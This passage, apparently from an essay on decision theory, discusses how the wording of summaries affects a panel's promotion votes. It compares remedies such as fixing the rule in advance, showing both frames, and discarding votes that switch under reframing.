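*Fixing the procedure before the case is known* makes sense if wording leads people into error. With no employee and no votes in view, members cannot choose a procedure for its result, and they have time to notice conflicts among their principles. The rule's wording may still affect how they choose, since "promote those who are competent and motivated" may appeal to people more or less than "reject those who are incompetent or unmotivated". But any such effect will apply to every later employee, and nobody can use it against a particular one. The panel also loses no information by deciding early, because members can still use anything the secretary knows about an employee when they judge him. The main drawback is rigidity, because a rule that suits promotions may be too lenient for posts where an unsuitable appointee could do serious harm. A firm can reduce this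 problem by setting separate rules for different kinds of post.

Under Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's criterion, members should see both frames, because this makes them aware of the wording's influence and leaves the choice to them. But a page with both summaries isn't neutral, because one has to come first, and in Gold and List's model the principle that a person reaches first can still prevail. The secretary should therefore randomise the order for each member.

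In the basketball experiment, students who read both figures rated the player at about 5.0 on average, compared with about 4.2 among those who read only one, so reading both did not produce a rating midway between those of the two single-figure groups. These students had also received an estimate of typical performance, which may explain part of the gap. Their ratings still differed depending on the estimate they received, so the panel's secretary should supply the usual figures as well as both wordings.

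*Counting only the choices that reframing doesn't change* applies Bernheim and Rangel's approach to a vote. This leaves out members 4 and 5, and the premise-based procedure wins three to two. With two options and two wordings, this method gives the same winner as adding together the ballots from a vote under each wording, because each person who switches adds one vote to each side. The panel's combined total is eight to six. Leaving out the switchers can therefore never overturn a result on which both wordings agree.

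This method is harder to defend when there are more wordings. Somebody has to list them, and that person can exclude opponents by adding a wording that makes them switch. If a third summary led members 1 and 2 to switch, only members 3, 6 and 7 would remain, and the conclusion-based procedure would win by two to one. The method can also exclude many people. In Bonnefon's "and" experiment, by the rough estimate above, 93 participants chose the premise-based verdict both times, 77 chose the conclusion-based verdict both times, and 90 switched. Discarding those who switched would remove about a third of the participants and leave a split of 55% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Many of those who switched may also have had a consistent reason, such as a wish to be lenient.

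If several trade-offs are permissible, a person who switches has expressed a reasonable opinion both times, and excluding her treats her opinions as worthless. Checking which choices survive reframing is more useful for warning a group about the effect of wording than for deciding which votes to count. A panel that votes under both summaries and gets the same result can go ahead. If the results differ, its members know that the wording would have decided the matter, and they can discuss whether the group owes the employee a verdict that it can support with reasons or one that most members accept.
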